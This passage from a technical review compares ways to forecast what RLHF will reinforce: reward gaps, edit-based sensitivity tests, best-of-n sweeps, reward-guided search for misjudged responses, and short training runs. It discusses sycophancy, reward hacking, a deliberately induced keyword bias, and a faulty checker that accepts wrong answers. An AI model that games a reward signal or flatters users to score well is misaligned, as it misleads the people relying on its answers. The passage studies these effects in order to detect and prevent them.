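Shapira and colleagues then split the prompts by whether the gap was positive or negative and ran best-of-n on each set, using a different language model to write the responses. As n grew, the selected responses agreed with the user more often on the positive set and less often on the negative set. The same model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning, but that comparison pooled all the prompts, so it doesn't test whether the sign of the gap predicts the direction of the change on each prompt.

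The best-of-n result supports the theory's prediction about direction, but the gap came from responses elicited by system prompts, half of them agreeing by design, rather than from what a policy writes unprompted. Shapira and colleagues also warn that the two system prompts may produce different styles, such as a more encouraging tone in the agreeing responses, and they did not control for length or sentiment. The measured gap could therefore differ from the gap in actual training, even if its sign usually carries over.

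They trace the gap to the comparisons used to train the reward model. If a Bradley–Terry model fits the annotators' choices perfectly, the reward gap equals the average log-odds that annotators prefer an agreeing response to a correcting one. This average can be negative even when agreement wins most comparisons. Suppose 80% of agreeing responses beat a correction with probability 0.7, while the other 20% are so bad that they win only 2% of the time. Agreement wins 56% of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds are −0.1, so weak optimisation would make the policy slightly less agreeable.

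### What a reward gap contains

A reward gap and a sensitivity are closely related, and a piece of standard algebra from causal inference connects them. For a response y that has the feature, let y⁻ be the same response with the feature removed and everything else left alone. Adding and subtracting the average score of these stripped responses gives

reward gap = E[r(y) − r(y⁻) | y has the feature] + (E[r(y⁻) | y has the feature] − E[r(y) | y lacks the feature])

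The expression before the plus sign is the ATT, the edit effect on responses that have the feature. The expression in brackets is the selection term, which compares the stripped responses with those that never had the feature. It therefore measures how much better or worse the policy's other choices are when it uses the feature. Medical statisticians use the same algebra to separate the effect of a drug from the effect of the patients who took it being sicker to begin with.

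In the self-praise example, the edit effect was 0.5 and the selection term was −0.8, so the reward gap was −0.3. The two approaches therefore give opposite directions for training. They give the same value only when the selection term is zero, as it would be if a policy added a stock closing phrase to good and bad answers alike. They give the same direction but different sizes when the selection term has the same sign as the edit effect or is smaller in magnitude. With a selection term of −0.2, self-praise would still become more common, but the edit effect of 0.5 would overstate the incentive of 0.3 by two thirds.

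The agreement also depends on which responses are edited. The algebra requires edits to this policy's own responses that have the feature, compared within each prompt. An ATU, or an average over responses from another source, may differ.

The two approaches can also lead to different corrections. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest change to the optimal policy that stops a feature from becoming more common. To make that change, a developer subtracts β · log(m₁/m₀) from the reward of every response with the feature, whenever that amount is positive. If rewards are constant within each group, the amount equals the reward gap. For self-praise with a gap of −0.3, the correction would be zero, whereas a developer who relied on edits would subtract 0.5. Shapira and colleagues haven't tested their penalty in training, and they note that it needs a detector of agreement that stays reliable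 when a policy optimises against it.

### A bias that travels with quality

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, built a policy with a very large selection term. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on two kinds of response to prompts containing "can you". The accurate, safe responses mentioned "AI" in almost every sentence, while the harmful, unhelpful ones never mentioned it. The resulting policy mentioned "AI" in 42.4% of its responses to such prompts and 11.8% of its responses to others. When GPT-4.1 ranked the policy's answers in groups of four, those that mentioned "AI" had an average rank of 1.73, compared with 2.59 for those that didn't.

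Hahm and colleagues then put this policy through ordinary RLHF. For each of 5,120 prompts, they made a preference pair from the best and worst of four responses. Only the better response contained the keyword in 41% of the pairs, and only the worse one did in 0.1%. They trained a reward model on these pairs and optimised the policy against it with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO raised the share of responses mentioning "AI" from 19% to 100%, while best-of-16 raised it from 20% to 60%.

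This reward model had learned to favor the word "AI" itself. Between two responses with similar content, it gave the one mentioning "AI" the higher score 77% of the time, so an edit-based test would have caught the problem. To see what happens without such a bias, Hahm and colleagues repeated best-of-n with four published reward models that had not been trained on the policy's output. The table compares each model's scores on matched pairs with its scores on the policy's own responses.

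| Reward model | Matched pairs in which the "AI" version wins | Matched pairs: mean with "AI" minus mean without | Policy's own responses: mean with "AI" minus mean without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward | 24.2% | −4.52 | +31.06 |
| SARM | 13.8% | −0.03 | +0.09 |
| URM | 12.9% | −1.57 | +6.54 |
| QRM | 30.3% | −0.36 | +1.02 |

All four reward models penalise the keyword in matched pairs but give higher scores to the policy's responses that contain it than to those that don't. With each model, the keyword became more common under best-of-n as n grew, whereas a developer who had tested only matched pairs would have expected it to become less common.

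The matched pairs came from GPT-4.1-mini, not from edits of the policy's responses, so subtracting one column from the other only roughly estimates the selection term. The averages for the policy's responses also pool different prompts, whose scores have no common zero. But best-of-n compares responses to the same prompt, so pooling can't explain why the keyword became more common.

Two further experiments suggest that the link with quality is the cause. When Hahm and colleagues trained a policy whose keyword responses were only slightly better than the rest, best-of-16 raised the keyword's rate from 11% to 33%. When the two kinds of response were about equally good, the rate didn't rise. They also ran best-of-n with SARM on two models designed to have no such link. Going from four samples to sixteen lowered the keyword's rate from 15.6% to 13.4% in one model and from 17.6% to 14.8% in the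 other. So the same reward model made the same word more common in one policy and less common in two others.

Hahm and colleagues created this link deliberately and leave open whether one as strong would arise in normal training. Their experiment shows that selection can outweigh sensitivity, but not how often it does.

### Forecasting the effect of a new reward model

A more ordinary policy gives a better idea of how often selection matters. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, compared the two approaches and fixed their forecasts before training began. They made eight altered versions of a reward model, each rewarding headers and bold text, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources more or less than a control version did. They then ran 200 training steps from each of six partly trained copies of a 1.7-billion-parameter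 policy, once with the control and once with each altered version, for 54 runs in all.

Before the runs, they sampled 16 responses to each of 200 prompts from every starting policy and scored them with all the reward models. One forecast used the covariance between a feature and the difference in score between the altered and control models. This relies on the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how selection changes the average of a trait. In one small training step, the average of a feature changes by the learning rate times its covariance with the reward, so a version of the covariance rule holds long before a policy reaches the optimum.

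The rival forecast used each feature's sensitivity, which Wang and colleagues call its price and define as the average fall in score when a script deletes the feature and keeps every other character. They multiplied the changes in these sensitivities by the covariances among the features in the policy's own responses. Even this edit-based forecast therefore used information about the policy, and the sensitivities alone would probably have done worse.

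Two of the altered reward models made responses run to the length limit, and Wang and colleagues excluded them under a rule set in advance. For the other six, both methods correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes on which the predictions agreed across starting policies. The covariance method explained 82% of the variation in the size of the changes in headers, list markers and length, compared with 50% for the price method.

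Nearly all of the difference between the methods came from length. The covariance method explained 84% of the change in length and the edit-based method 7%, while both did reasonably well on formatting. The edit-based method had no separate measurement for length, because a script can't delete length and leave the rest of the response intact. Wang and colleagues think that a reward model trained to reward headers also gave higher scores to the longer responses in which headers appear. Comparing whole responses captures that side effect, which measurements of individual edits leave out. On the four formatting features alone, each with its own fitted coefficient, the methods were close, at 75% and 81%. Edits may therefore work nearly as well for forecasting only the feature that a developer has just changed.

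The result held up in other settings. Wang and colleagues replaced the original reward model with three that had trained on more data or used a different base model, and kept the coefficients from the earlier runs. The covariance method explained 66% of the change. With GRPO, after they adjusted for its division by the standard deviation, the covariance method explained 75% of the change, compared with 55% for the edit-based method.

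But in practice a policy moves much less than the optimum implies. In these runs β was 0.005, so the covariance should in theory be multiplied by 1/β, or 200, but the fitted multipliers were between 41 and 49. The covariance also changed during training. In one test, Wang and colleagues lowered the reward for formatting and measured the covariance again after 400 steps. The incentive had doubled at β = 0.02 and changed sign at β = 0.005.

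They used the same method to forecast the difference between the training reward and the scores of two stronger reward models, a rough measure of reward hacking. Over the first 30 steps, the forecast ranked the six altered models almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.94. By step 200 the correlation was −0.77. The order did hold for the three replacement models, but a covariance measured at the start is clearly a short-range forecast. All of this evidence comes from one small policy and others closely related to it.

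### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an on-policy comparison in commercial training. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's responses and "gremlin" 52% more common. A larger rise followed with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that the words clustered among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality. Responses with that personality made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

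OpenAI suspected the training that taught models to adopt a personality. Its researchers took responses generated during reinforcement learning and compared those that mentioned goblins or gremlins with others written for the same task. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to the responses with the creatures in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. This comparison amounts to measuring a reward gap within tasks, on text the policy had written, and it identified the likely source among several reward signals.

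The comparison establishes only an association between goblins and higher scores. The reward was supposed to encourage playful language, and a response that mentioned a goblin may well have been more playful throughout. OpenAI reports no test that replaced the goblin with a plainer word and rescored the response, so the audit can't show whether the word itself or the rest of the response raised the score. OpenAI also reports how many datasets had a positive gap, but not how large the gaps were.

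The fix doesn't show how much the reward alone contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once. It retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured the creatures and filtered out training data that mentioned them. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI also added an instruction to suppress the words in Codex, its coding tool.

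The goblins also spread in a way that the covariance theorem doesn't predict. OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy system prompt, but goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without it. The theorem treats each prompt separately, as if a policy could change its answers to one prompt without affecting the others, but real policies use the same weights for every prompt. OpenAI suggests that the goblins also spread through training data, since later models trained on text by earlier ones that mentioned the creatures.

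Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, measured the effect of shared weights in a model small enough that they could calculate the probability of every possible answer. The model answered 64 single-digit multiplication prompts, and a faulty checker accepted both the right answer and one particular wrong answer to each. Both earned the same reward, so at the KL-regularised optimum the wrong answers would keep their original share of the accepted answers, about 13%.

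With shared weights, the outcome depended on the other prompts. If each wrong answer was accepted on only one prompt, its share fell to 2.5%, because training on the prompts where it was rejected lowered its probability on every prompt. If the same wrong answer was accepted on all 64 prompts, its share ended at 16% on average, but the results varied too much to distinguish this from no change. At three times the learning rate, the share rose in all ten repetitions, by an average of 60 percentage points. When Li and colleagues gave each prompt its own weights, the other prompts no longer affected the outcome. A developer who wants to forecast a feature's rate on one set of prompts may therefore need to measure its covariance with the reward on the other prompts too.

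### The objection that a gap has no explanation

Researchers who prefer controlled edits object that a reward gap doesn't show what the reward model responds to. OpenAI's audit partly supports this objection. If playful writing in general earned more reward, penalising two words would leave the incentive in place, and a policy could still earn that reward with other words. OpenAI found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons among the verbal tics in GPT-5.5's training data. Edits would have helped OpenAI decide whether to remove a word, change the reward for playfulness or leave both alone.

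A reward gap is also measured for one policy at one time, but the reward model's sensitivity can carry over to other policies. Hahm and colleagues trained reward models on preference pairs from their manipulated policy, then used those reward models to train two clean models, in which the keyword had no link with quality. After PPO, the keyword's rate had risen from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. A developer who knew only the first policy's reward gap couldn't have predicted whether the problem would recur in a new policy trained with the same reward model.

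Defenders of on-policy comparison can reply that the training algorithm doesn't take into account why a response scored well either. PPO and GRPO use one score for the whole response, so they reinforce a feature that merely accompanies good answers as much as one that raises the score directly. Forecasting what this policy will do next therefore doesn't require separating the two, and a forecast based only on the edit effect leaves out part of the incentive.

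If the gaps change, a developer can measure them again for each new policy and at intervals during training. This takes little compute compared with the training itself. In Wang and colleagues' study, sampling, scoring and reward-model training together took under 100 GPU-hours, against about 2,950 for the reinforcement learning. The reply is convincing for forecasts over a short stretch of training, but it doesn't help a developer decide what to change in the reward model. A positive gap can arise because the reward model rewards the feature itself or because the policy happens to use the feature in its best work, and the two cases need different repairs.

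## The case for optimising against the reward and observing the result

Edit-based tests and reward gaps both rely on responses that the researcher already has. Training moves the policy towards responses that were rare or absent among them, and its final behaviour depends on how the reward model scores those. For example, Wang, Zhang and colleagues' forecast of reward hacking soon became inaccurate for their altered reward models. Some researchers conclude that to learn what optimisation will produce, they have to optimise against the reward model and count features in the responses before and after. Best-of-n sampling does this with little compute, reward-guided decoding needs more, and a short run of reinforcement learning needs the most.

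### Best-of-n sweeps

In a best-of-n sweep, a researcher samples many responses to each prompt, scores them, and records how often the top-scoring response has the feature as n grows. One set of 1,024 responses per prompt is enough for the whole sweep, because smaller groups taken from it give the results for smaller n.

To compare a sweep with training, the researcher needs to know how far each n moves the policy. Let U again be the share of the policy's responses that score no higher than a given one. If no two draws are identical or tied, best-of-n multiplies a response's probability by n·U^(n−1), the factor behind the covariance formula for best-of-n. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over the selected responses. Their average log U is −1/n, so

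KL = log n + (n − 1) · E[log U] = log n − (n − 1)/n

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this formula is only an upper bound, though many papers treat it as exact. In the paper's simplest counterexample, a policy has two equally likely answers and one scores higher. Best-of-n can at most double the probability of the better answer, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, however large n is.

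The table gives the bound for several values of n, along with the exact divergence in the two-answer case. The last column uses the earlier example, in which half of a policy's responses agree with the user and score 1. Corrections score 0, except for one in a hundred, which scores 5.

| n | Upper bound on KL | Exact KL with two equally likely answers | Rate of agreement with the user |
|---|---|---|---|
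| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 92% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.69 | 73% |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 0.69 | 0.6% |

The reward gap in this example favours agreement, and best-of-4 seems to confirm it. With 1,024 draws, nearly every group contains one of the rare high-scoring corrections, so agreement almost disappears. A researcher who tested only best-of-4 would wrongly conclude that strong optimisation also favours agreement.

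Beirami and colleagues also show that the formula's error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the policy's most likely response. For n = 64, the error stays below 0.1 if no response is more likely than about one in 80,000. Long free-form answers usually meet that condition. For one-word answers, which don't, a large n suggests much stronger optimisation than actually occurs.

The bound on divergence also limits how far a sweep can reach. Increasing the number of draws sixteenfold, from 64 to 1,024, raises the bound by only 2.76. Taking a feature from one response in a million to nearly all of them requires a divergence of about 13.8, which would take about 2.7 million draws per prompt.

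### Reward-guided decoding

A researcher can reach less likely responses by using the reward model while the policy writes. At each step, the reward model scores the text so far with each of the policy's k most likely next tokens (words or parts of words) added. The decoder then picks the token with the best combination of score and probability. With five candidates per step, a response of 200 tokens takes 1,000 scores, compared with 16 for best-of-16. But if the decoder picks a token with a probability of 10% at just twenty of those steps, the response is too unlikely for any feasible best-of-n to find.

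Developers train reward models on complete responses, so the score for half a sentence only roughly predicts the score of the finished text. A policy trained under a KL penalty may also be unable to learn to produce a response this unlikely.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use guided decoding to search for responses that a reward model misjudges. Their method, REFORM, starts from a preference pair and looks for a good response that scores below the rejected one and a bad response that scores above the chosen one.

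To find good responses with low scores, they take a policy that follows the preference data and let the decoder work against the reward. From the policy's five most likely tokens, the decoder picks the one that minimises

r(x, text so far + token) − α · log π(token | x, text so far)

The log π term keeps the text fluent, and a larger α gives it more weight. Since every candidate is a token that a well-behaved policy might write, the response tends to stay good while its score falls. To find bad responses with high scores, Pathmanathan and Huang train a second policy on the same data with the preferences reversed. The decoder then picks the token that maximises r + α · log π. In one example, a user asks how to steal personal data without being noticed. The dataset's chosen response scored 3.4, while a badly misspelled harmful answer from REFORM scored 6.0.

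The REFORM paper compares its method with random perturbations and with the attribute-based edits of Jiang and colleagues, using 512 test pairs from each of two safety datasets. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 judged whether each altered response was still good or bad, as intended. REFORM was clearly better at finding good responses with low scores. For bad responses with high scores, the simpler methods did about as well, and REFORM missed some failures. It found more of these failures when the decoder could choose among ten tokens, but the text became less readable.

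In a workshop version of the paper, Pathmanathan and Huang claim this advantage "at equal budget". They sampled only once for each test example, so the budgets seem to be equal in attempts but not necessarily in computation. REFORM needs one policy that follows the preferences, another that violates them, and several reward-model scores per token. The attribute-based edits need calls to a large commercial model and a list of features to try.

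Pathmanathan and Huang then used the failures to repair the reward model. They took the 5% of training pairs that it already fitted best, because their earlier work suggested that such pairs most influence what a reward model learns. They generated altered versions, kept those the reward model misjudged, and added them with the correct labels. This enlarged the Anthropic dataset by a tenth, from 42,537 pairs to 46,790, and they trained a new reward model on all of it.

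They tested the new model on padded, repetitive and misspelled responses and on responses with harmful words in capitals. The workshop version reports an average gain in robustness of 35–45%, although the new model did slightly worse on capitals. Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Training from scratch mattered, because fine-tuning the existing reward model on the failures alone reduced its accuracy on the second dataset to 51.5%, barely above chance.

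Policies optimised against the repaired reward model were about as harmless and readable as before, or slightly better, under best-of-16, PPO and a method that trains directly on preference pairs. But Pathmanathan and Huang did not test whether a policy trained on the original reward would have exploited the failures that REFORM found. They give a good reason to doubt that it would have exploited many of them. Training keeps a policy close to its starting point, so a high score for misspelled text has little effect on a policy that doesn't misspell. REFORM is good at finding errors to repair in a reward model, but those errors don't show what a particular policy will exploit.

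### A short training run

Starting the intended training and stopping early takes the most compute of the options. The researcher trains the policy for a few hundred steps with the planned algorithm and KL coefficient, saves copies at intervals, and counts features in the saved copies' responses to a fixed set of prompts. In Wang, Zhang and colleagues' study, a 200-step run with a 1.7-billion-parameter policy took about 55 GPU-hours on average.

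Lamparth and colleagues used runs of this kind to test a common remedy for long-winded answers, subtracting a penalty from the reward for every token. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps, with a penalty of zero, four or eight reward points per 100 tokens, using four random seeds for each setting. The penalty shortened the responses, but it also made the policy express more confidence and answer fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test stayed the same. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy remained at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the changes, not reinforcement learning in general.

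An edit-based test of length would have shown only that the penalty worked. Lamparth and colleagues found the side effect because they trained a policy and measured confidence as well as length. A developer who saves the responses from a run can also later count features that nobody thought to measure beforehand.

### Benchmark scores and trained policies

A reward model's benchmark score may not predict the policy it would produce, so a developer has reason to optimise against the reward and observe the result. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) notes that benchmark responses may differ substantially from the policy's own.

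*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reported an early sign of the problem. It compared two reward models with 13 billion parameters each, one trained on a single dataset and the other on a larger mixture. The mixture raised the RewardBench score from 61.0 to 79.8 and improved best-of-n results. Yet the policy trained with PPO against the higher-scoring model averaged 61.6 across the evaluations, compared with 62.2 for the policy trained against the other. A difference of 0.6 points is too small to show that the higher-scoring model was worse, but its gain of almost 19 points on RewardBench evidently brought no overall improvement in the policy.

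In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the result of optimising against it. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels reversed, then treated each in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect copies. For each copy, they measured how much of the possible gain in true reward a policy achieved by optimising the copy. The rank correlation between a copy's accuracy and the policy's result was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Policies trained on equally accurate copies could still get quite different results.

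Wen and colleagues found that testing a reward model's accuracy on responses from the policy to be trained didn't consistently improve forecasts of the results of optimisation. Accuracy on those responses had a correlation of 0.64 with best-of-n results, lower than for the original mixture of responses, and 0.65 with PPO results, slightly higher than for the mixture. The quality of the test responses mattered more. For PPO, the most informative pairs combined excellent and middling responses, probably because PPO pushes a policy into that range. For best-of-n, pairs of middling and poor responses worked better. This favours the view that samples from the current policy aren't enough, since strong optimisation depends on distinctions among responses that the policy seldom writes at first. But Wen and colleagues created errors by reversing labels, and a real reward model's errors may be more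 systematic.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison, in *RewardBench 2*. They scored 113 reward models on a new benchmark and used each one to choose among 16 responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model. Benchmark scores correlated with best-of-16 performance at 0.87. They then trained the same model with PPO against 17 of the reward models, five of which are shown in the table. Skywork and Tulu are preference datasets. The best-of-16 and PPO columns average different sets of tasks, so the figures are comparable only within a column. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 on the PPO column's tasks.

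| Reward model built from | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Skywork and Tulu | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork and Tulu | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork only | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu only | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, with preferences reversed | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

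The benchmark identified terrible reward models. Among the nine reasonable ones that shared the policy's lineage and training prompts, benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, but PPO results all fell between 59.5 and 60.7. The three reward models built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores of the 17 and the best results in best-of-16, yet they barely improved the policy under PPO. Tulu and Llama Instruct share a base model, so a difference in later training was enough to produce this effect. Reward models built from Llama also did well on other benchmarks.

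Malik and colleagues recommend building the reward model from a relative of the policy, using the recipe of a high-scoring reward model rather than the model itself. They don't establish why lineage matters, but in a separate test they found that reward models slightly favour responses from the model they were built on, which may be part of the explanation.

These results weaken the case for benchmarks and for using best-of-n as a substitute for training. Best-of-16 and PPO started from the same policy, and best-of-16 ranked the Llama-based reward models highest. Best-of-16 can diverge from that policy by at most 1.84, while PPO can go much further. However, Malik and colleagues measured answer quality, which may be harder to predict than the direction in which one feature changes. In Hahm and colleagues' keyword experiment, best-of-16 correctly predicted the direction of the change under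 PPO and understated only its size.

### One policy, one optimiser, one budget

Critics object that the result of such a test applies only to the run that produced it. The same feature may move the other way under a different policy, as the keyword did in Hahm and colleagues' experiments. A reward model that looked excellent with one optimiser may be nearly useless with another. The result also depends on the length of the run, since 100 steps would have been too few to reveal the slow exploit in Wang, Hao and colleagues' experiment with a known bonus.

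For a developer about to train one policy with one algorithm, this dependence is mostly an advantage, because the test uses the conditions that matter. Someone who needs a broader answer can vary the conditions. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using at least two reference policies and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy alongside accuracy. If a feature becomes common in a test, optimisation can clearly reach it, but a feature that doesn't become common might still do so with a different policy or a longer run.

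A second complaint is that developers get the result only after they have built the reward model and chosen a policy, and that they must repeat the test after every repair. Starting with a best-of-n sweep helps, since it takes the fewest resources, needing only the reward model and the starting policy. But an edit-based test remains more practical for someone who releases a reward model for others to use, since they can't know which policies those users will train.

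### Finding the cause afterwards

Observing a trained policy also can't show whether bad behaviour comes from the reward model or from the optimisation process, as Wen and colleagues point out. If self-praise rises from 5% of responses to 40%, the reward model may favour it directly, the policy may use it in answers that score well for other reasons, or training on other prompts may have spread it.

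Edits can help separate these explanations once the run is over. The researcher deletes the self-praise from the trained policy's boastful responses and scores them again. If the average score falls by half a point, the reward model is rewarding the self-praise itself and needs correcting. If the score hardly changes, the policy is probably earning its reward through something that accompanies self-praise. If the boastful responses scored no higher than the others even before the edit, the optimiser or the other prompts are the more likely cause. Edits are more useful at this stage than before training, because the researcher now knows which features to test and has responses that the policy actually wrote.

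The same step would help with REFORM, which finds failures but not the reasons for them, as Pathmanathan and Huang acknowledge. In one example, a user asks for help with a cyberattack on a bank. A refusal written in erratic capitals scored −1.2, while the dataset's two responses, which both offered advice, scored 3.3 and 2.1. Pathmanathan and Huang label this a failure of capitalisation, but the reward model may have penalised the refusal itself, particularly as the dataset's preferred answer was harmful. Rewriting the refusal with normal capitalisation and rescoring it would show how much of the penalty came from the capitals.

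## Edited responses that the policy would not write

Training scores text that the policy wrote, while an edit-based test scores text that someone or something else has altered. Sometimes the policy might well have written the altered text itself, as when a script deletes a stock closing phrase from a chatbot's answer. Other edits produce text that a policy answering the original prompt would hardly ever write. Reber and colleagues print ten samples of GPT-4o changing the sentiment of dialogue responses. In one, an answer recommending a seafood soup becomes "Certainly! Bouillabaisse is a disappointing example of a seafood soup". In another, a list of what a criminal justice degree can do for a student becomes a list of what it can't.

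These two edits also produced the largest score differences of the ten. Averaged over all ten samples, the double-rewrite estimate of positive sentiment's effect is 0.020 on the reward model's scale. Without these two, it is 0.010. Ten samples are far too few to estimate the true effect, but they show that two unnatural texts can account for most of a measured sensitivity. The low scores may well be correct, since these are bad answers, but a policy that never writes such answers will never receive those scores.

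### The overlap condition

Suppose doctors give a drug to every patient with severe disease. Their records can't show the drug's effect in severe cases, because there are no untreated severe cases to compare. To estimate a treatment's effect from records, statisticians need both treated and untreated cases at every level of the other relevant characteristics. They call this condition overlap, or positivity.

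The same condition applies to a policy's responses. Let c be the content of a response apart from the feature, and let p_c be the share of the policy's responses with content c that have the feature. Overlap holds where p_c is strictly between 0 and 1. It fails for the response that recommends a "disappointing" bouillabaisse, because the policy never disparages a dish it recommends.

In a medical study, a failure of overlap leaves a gap in the data. An edit fills the gap, since a reward model returns a number for any text at all. To see what that number is worth for training, take the covariance between the feature g and the reward r, which sets the initial direction of the policy's change, and split it by content:

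Cov(g, r) = Σ_c P(c) · p_c(1 − p_c) · Δ_c + Cov_c(p_c, r̄_c)

Here Δ_c is the average difference in reward between responses with content c that have the feature and those that lack it, and r̄_c is the average reward for that content. If c includes everything else that affects the score, Δ_c is also what a perfect edit would measure. The last term reflects selection, the policy's tendency to use the feature with content that scores well or badly. The edit effect appears only in the first term, where its weight p_c(1 − p_c) is zero wherever overlap fails, that is, where p_c is 0 or 1.

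For example, suppose half of a policy's responses to a prompt are full answers and half are apologies for not having one. The policy praises itself in 40% of the full answers and in none of the apologies. Adding self-praise raises the score of a full answer by 0.1 and that of an apology by 1.5, perhaps because the reward model's training data contained no boastful apologies. A researcher who edits every response will report an average effect of 0.8. The first term of the covariance is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.012. If she uses the average effect instead of 0.1, she will get 0.096, which is eight times too large.

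Whether overlap holds depends on how finely the researcher describes the content. In *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, Gui and Veitch (2022) study how an email's politeness affects how quickly people reply. If c is the entire text of the email, it determines whether the email is polite, so p_c is always 0 or 1 and overlap fails everywhere. Their solution is to discard whatever indicates the tone but has no other bearing on the outcome. They reduce each email to two predictions, the expected reply time if it is polite and if it is rude, and check whether those two numbers reveal the tone. If they do, overlap fails even with this reduced description. A researcher testing a reward model likewise needs a description of content that includes topic and correctness, for example, but leaves out the exact wording.

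### One exact string and the feature it contains

That the policy is very unlikely to write an edited response is not enough reason to reject it, because the policy's own samples are just as improbable. If each token in a 200-token response has a probability of one half, the whole response has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. Almost none of the policy's samples will ever occur twice.

The probability that matters for training is the total over all responses with the feature,

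P(feature | x) = Σ π(y | x), summed over every y that has the feature

or the same total within one kind of content, which gives p_c. A policy might never write "This is a thorough and carefully checked answer" and still praise itself in one response out of five. The inserted sentence can then stand for all the other boasts, as long as the reward model treats them alike, which the researcher can check by inserting several different wordings. Training generalises in a similar way, since making one boast more probable tends to make similar ones more probable too.

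Conversely, a policy may never write an edited response even if the response's words and the edited feature are both common in its outputs. For example, a policy may often be negative about bad films and often recommend soup, but never be negative about a soup it recommends.

### Scores for unfamiliar text

Statisticians had a version of this dispute before reward models were common. A popular way to measure the importance of one input to a model is to shuffle its values among the cases and see how much worse the predictions become. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) objects that shuffling creates impossible cases. If a medical model uses both sex and pregnancy, for example, shuffling the pregnancy column produces records of pregnant men.

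They show the consequences in a simulation with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that have a correlation of 0.9. The outcome depends only on x₁. A random forest, a flexible model made of many decision trees, learned this fairly well where it had data. But it had almost no examples where x₁ was high and x₂ was low, and its predictions there depended on both inputs. Shuffling moved many test cases into such regions, so x₂ appeared to matter. In related simulations, linear models gave correct rankings however strong the correlation was. The problem therefore requires both correlated inputs and a flexible model, and these are both present when a reward model scores text. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, repeat the criticism and propose methods that restrict which combinations of inputs a test may create.

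Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, accept that if a trained model's output changes after an edit, the edit caused the change. But they argue that when the new text is odd, the change doesn't reflect what the model learned. They imagine a classifier trained on single words and tested by replacing each word with a mask token that never appeared in training. Its prediction for the mask can't come from the data, so it must come largely from the random starting weights and the designer's settings.

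Hase and colleagues trained some text classifiers on ordinary inputs and others on both ordinary and partly masked inputs. They searched for the words whose removal most reduced each classifier's confidence. With a simple random search, the reduction was up to 24 points smaller for the classifiers trained on masked inputs. Much of those words' apparent importance therefore seems to have come from the masked text being unfamiliar.

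The reply is stronger for reward models than for classifiers, because training uses one particular reward model, including its arbitrary scores. An arbitrary bonus for text unfamiliar to the reward model is a real incentive if the policy often writes such text, but has no effect if the policy never does. A researcher can look for arbitrary scores by training several reward models on the same data with different random seeds. Widely different scores for an edit suggest that the models are extrapolating, but only samples from the policy can show whether those scores affect training.

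### The rewriter's style

A rewriting model also brings its own style, and reward models may respond to that. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested whether the score of a response depends on how typical it is of a particular language model. They took 2,400 user prompts with two responses each, from a dataset written by 24 language models. For each response y they computed its log-probability under a language model m and divided by its length in bytes, because different models split text into different tokens:

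s_m(y | x) = log P_m(y | x) / bytes(y)

This number is high for any predictable text, so Fein and colleagues subtracted its median over nine other language models. The difference measures how much more natural the response is for model m than for the others. They then calculated the rank correlation between this difference and the scores from five reward models. The table gives the average absolute correlation over all ten language models and the individual results for four of them.

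| Reward model | Average size | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.11 | −0.12 | 0.01 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.05 | −0.21 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.17 | −0.01 | −0.12 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.12 |
| DeBERTa | 0.10 | 0.18 | −0.01 | −0.23 | 0.16 |

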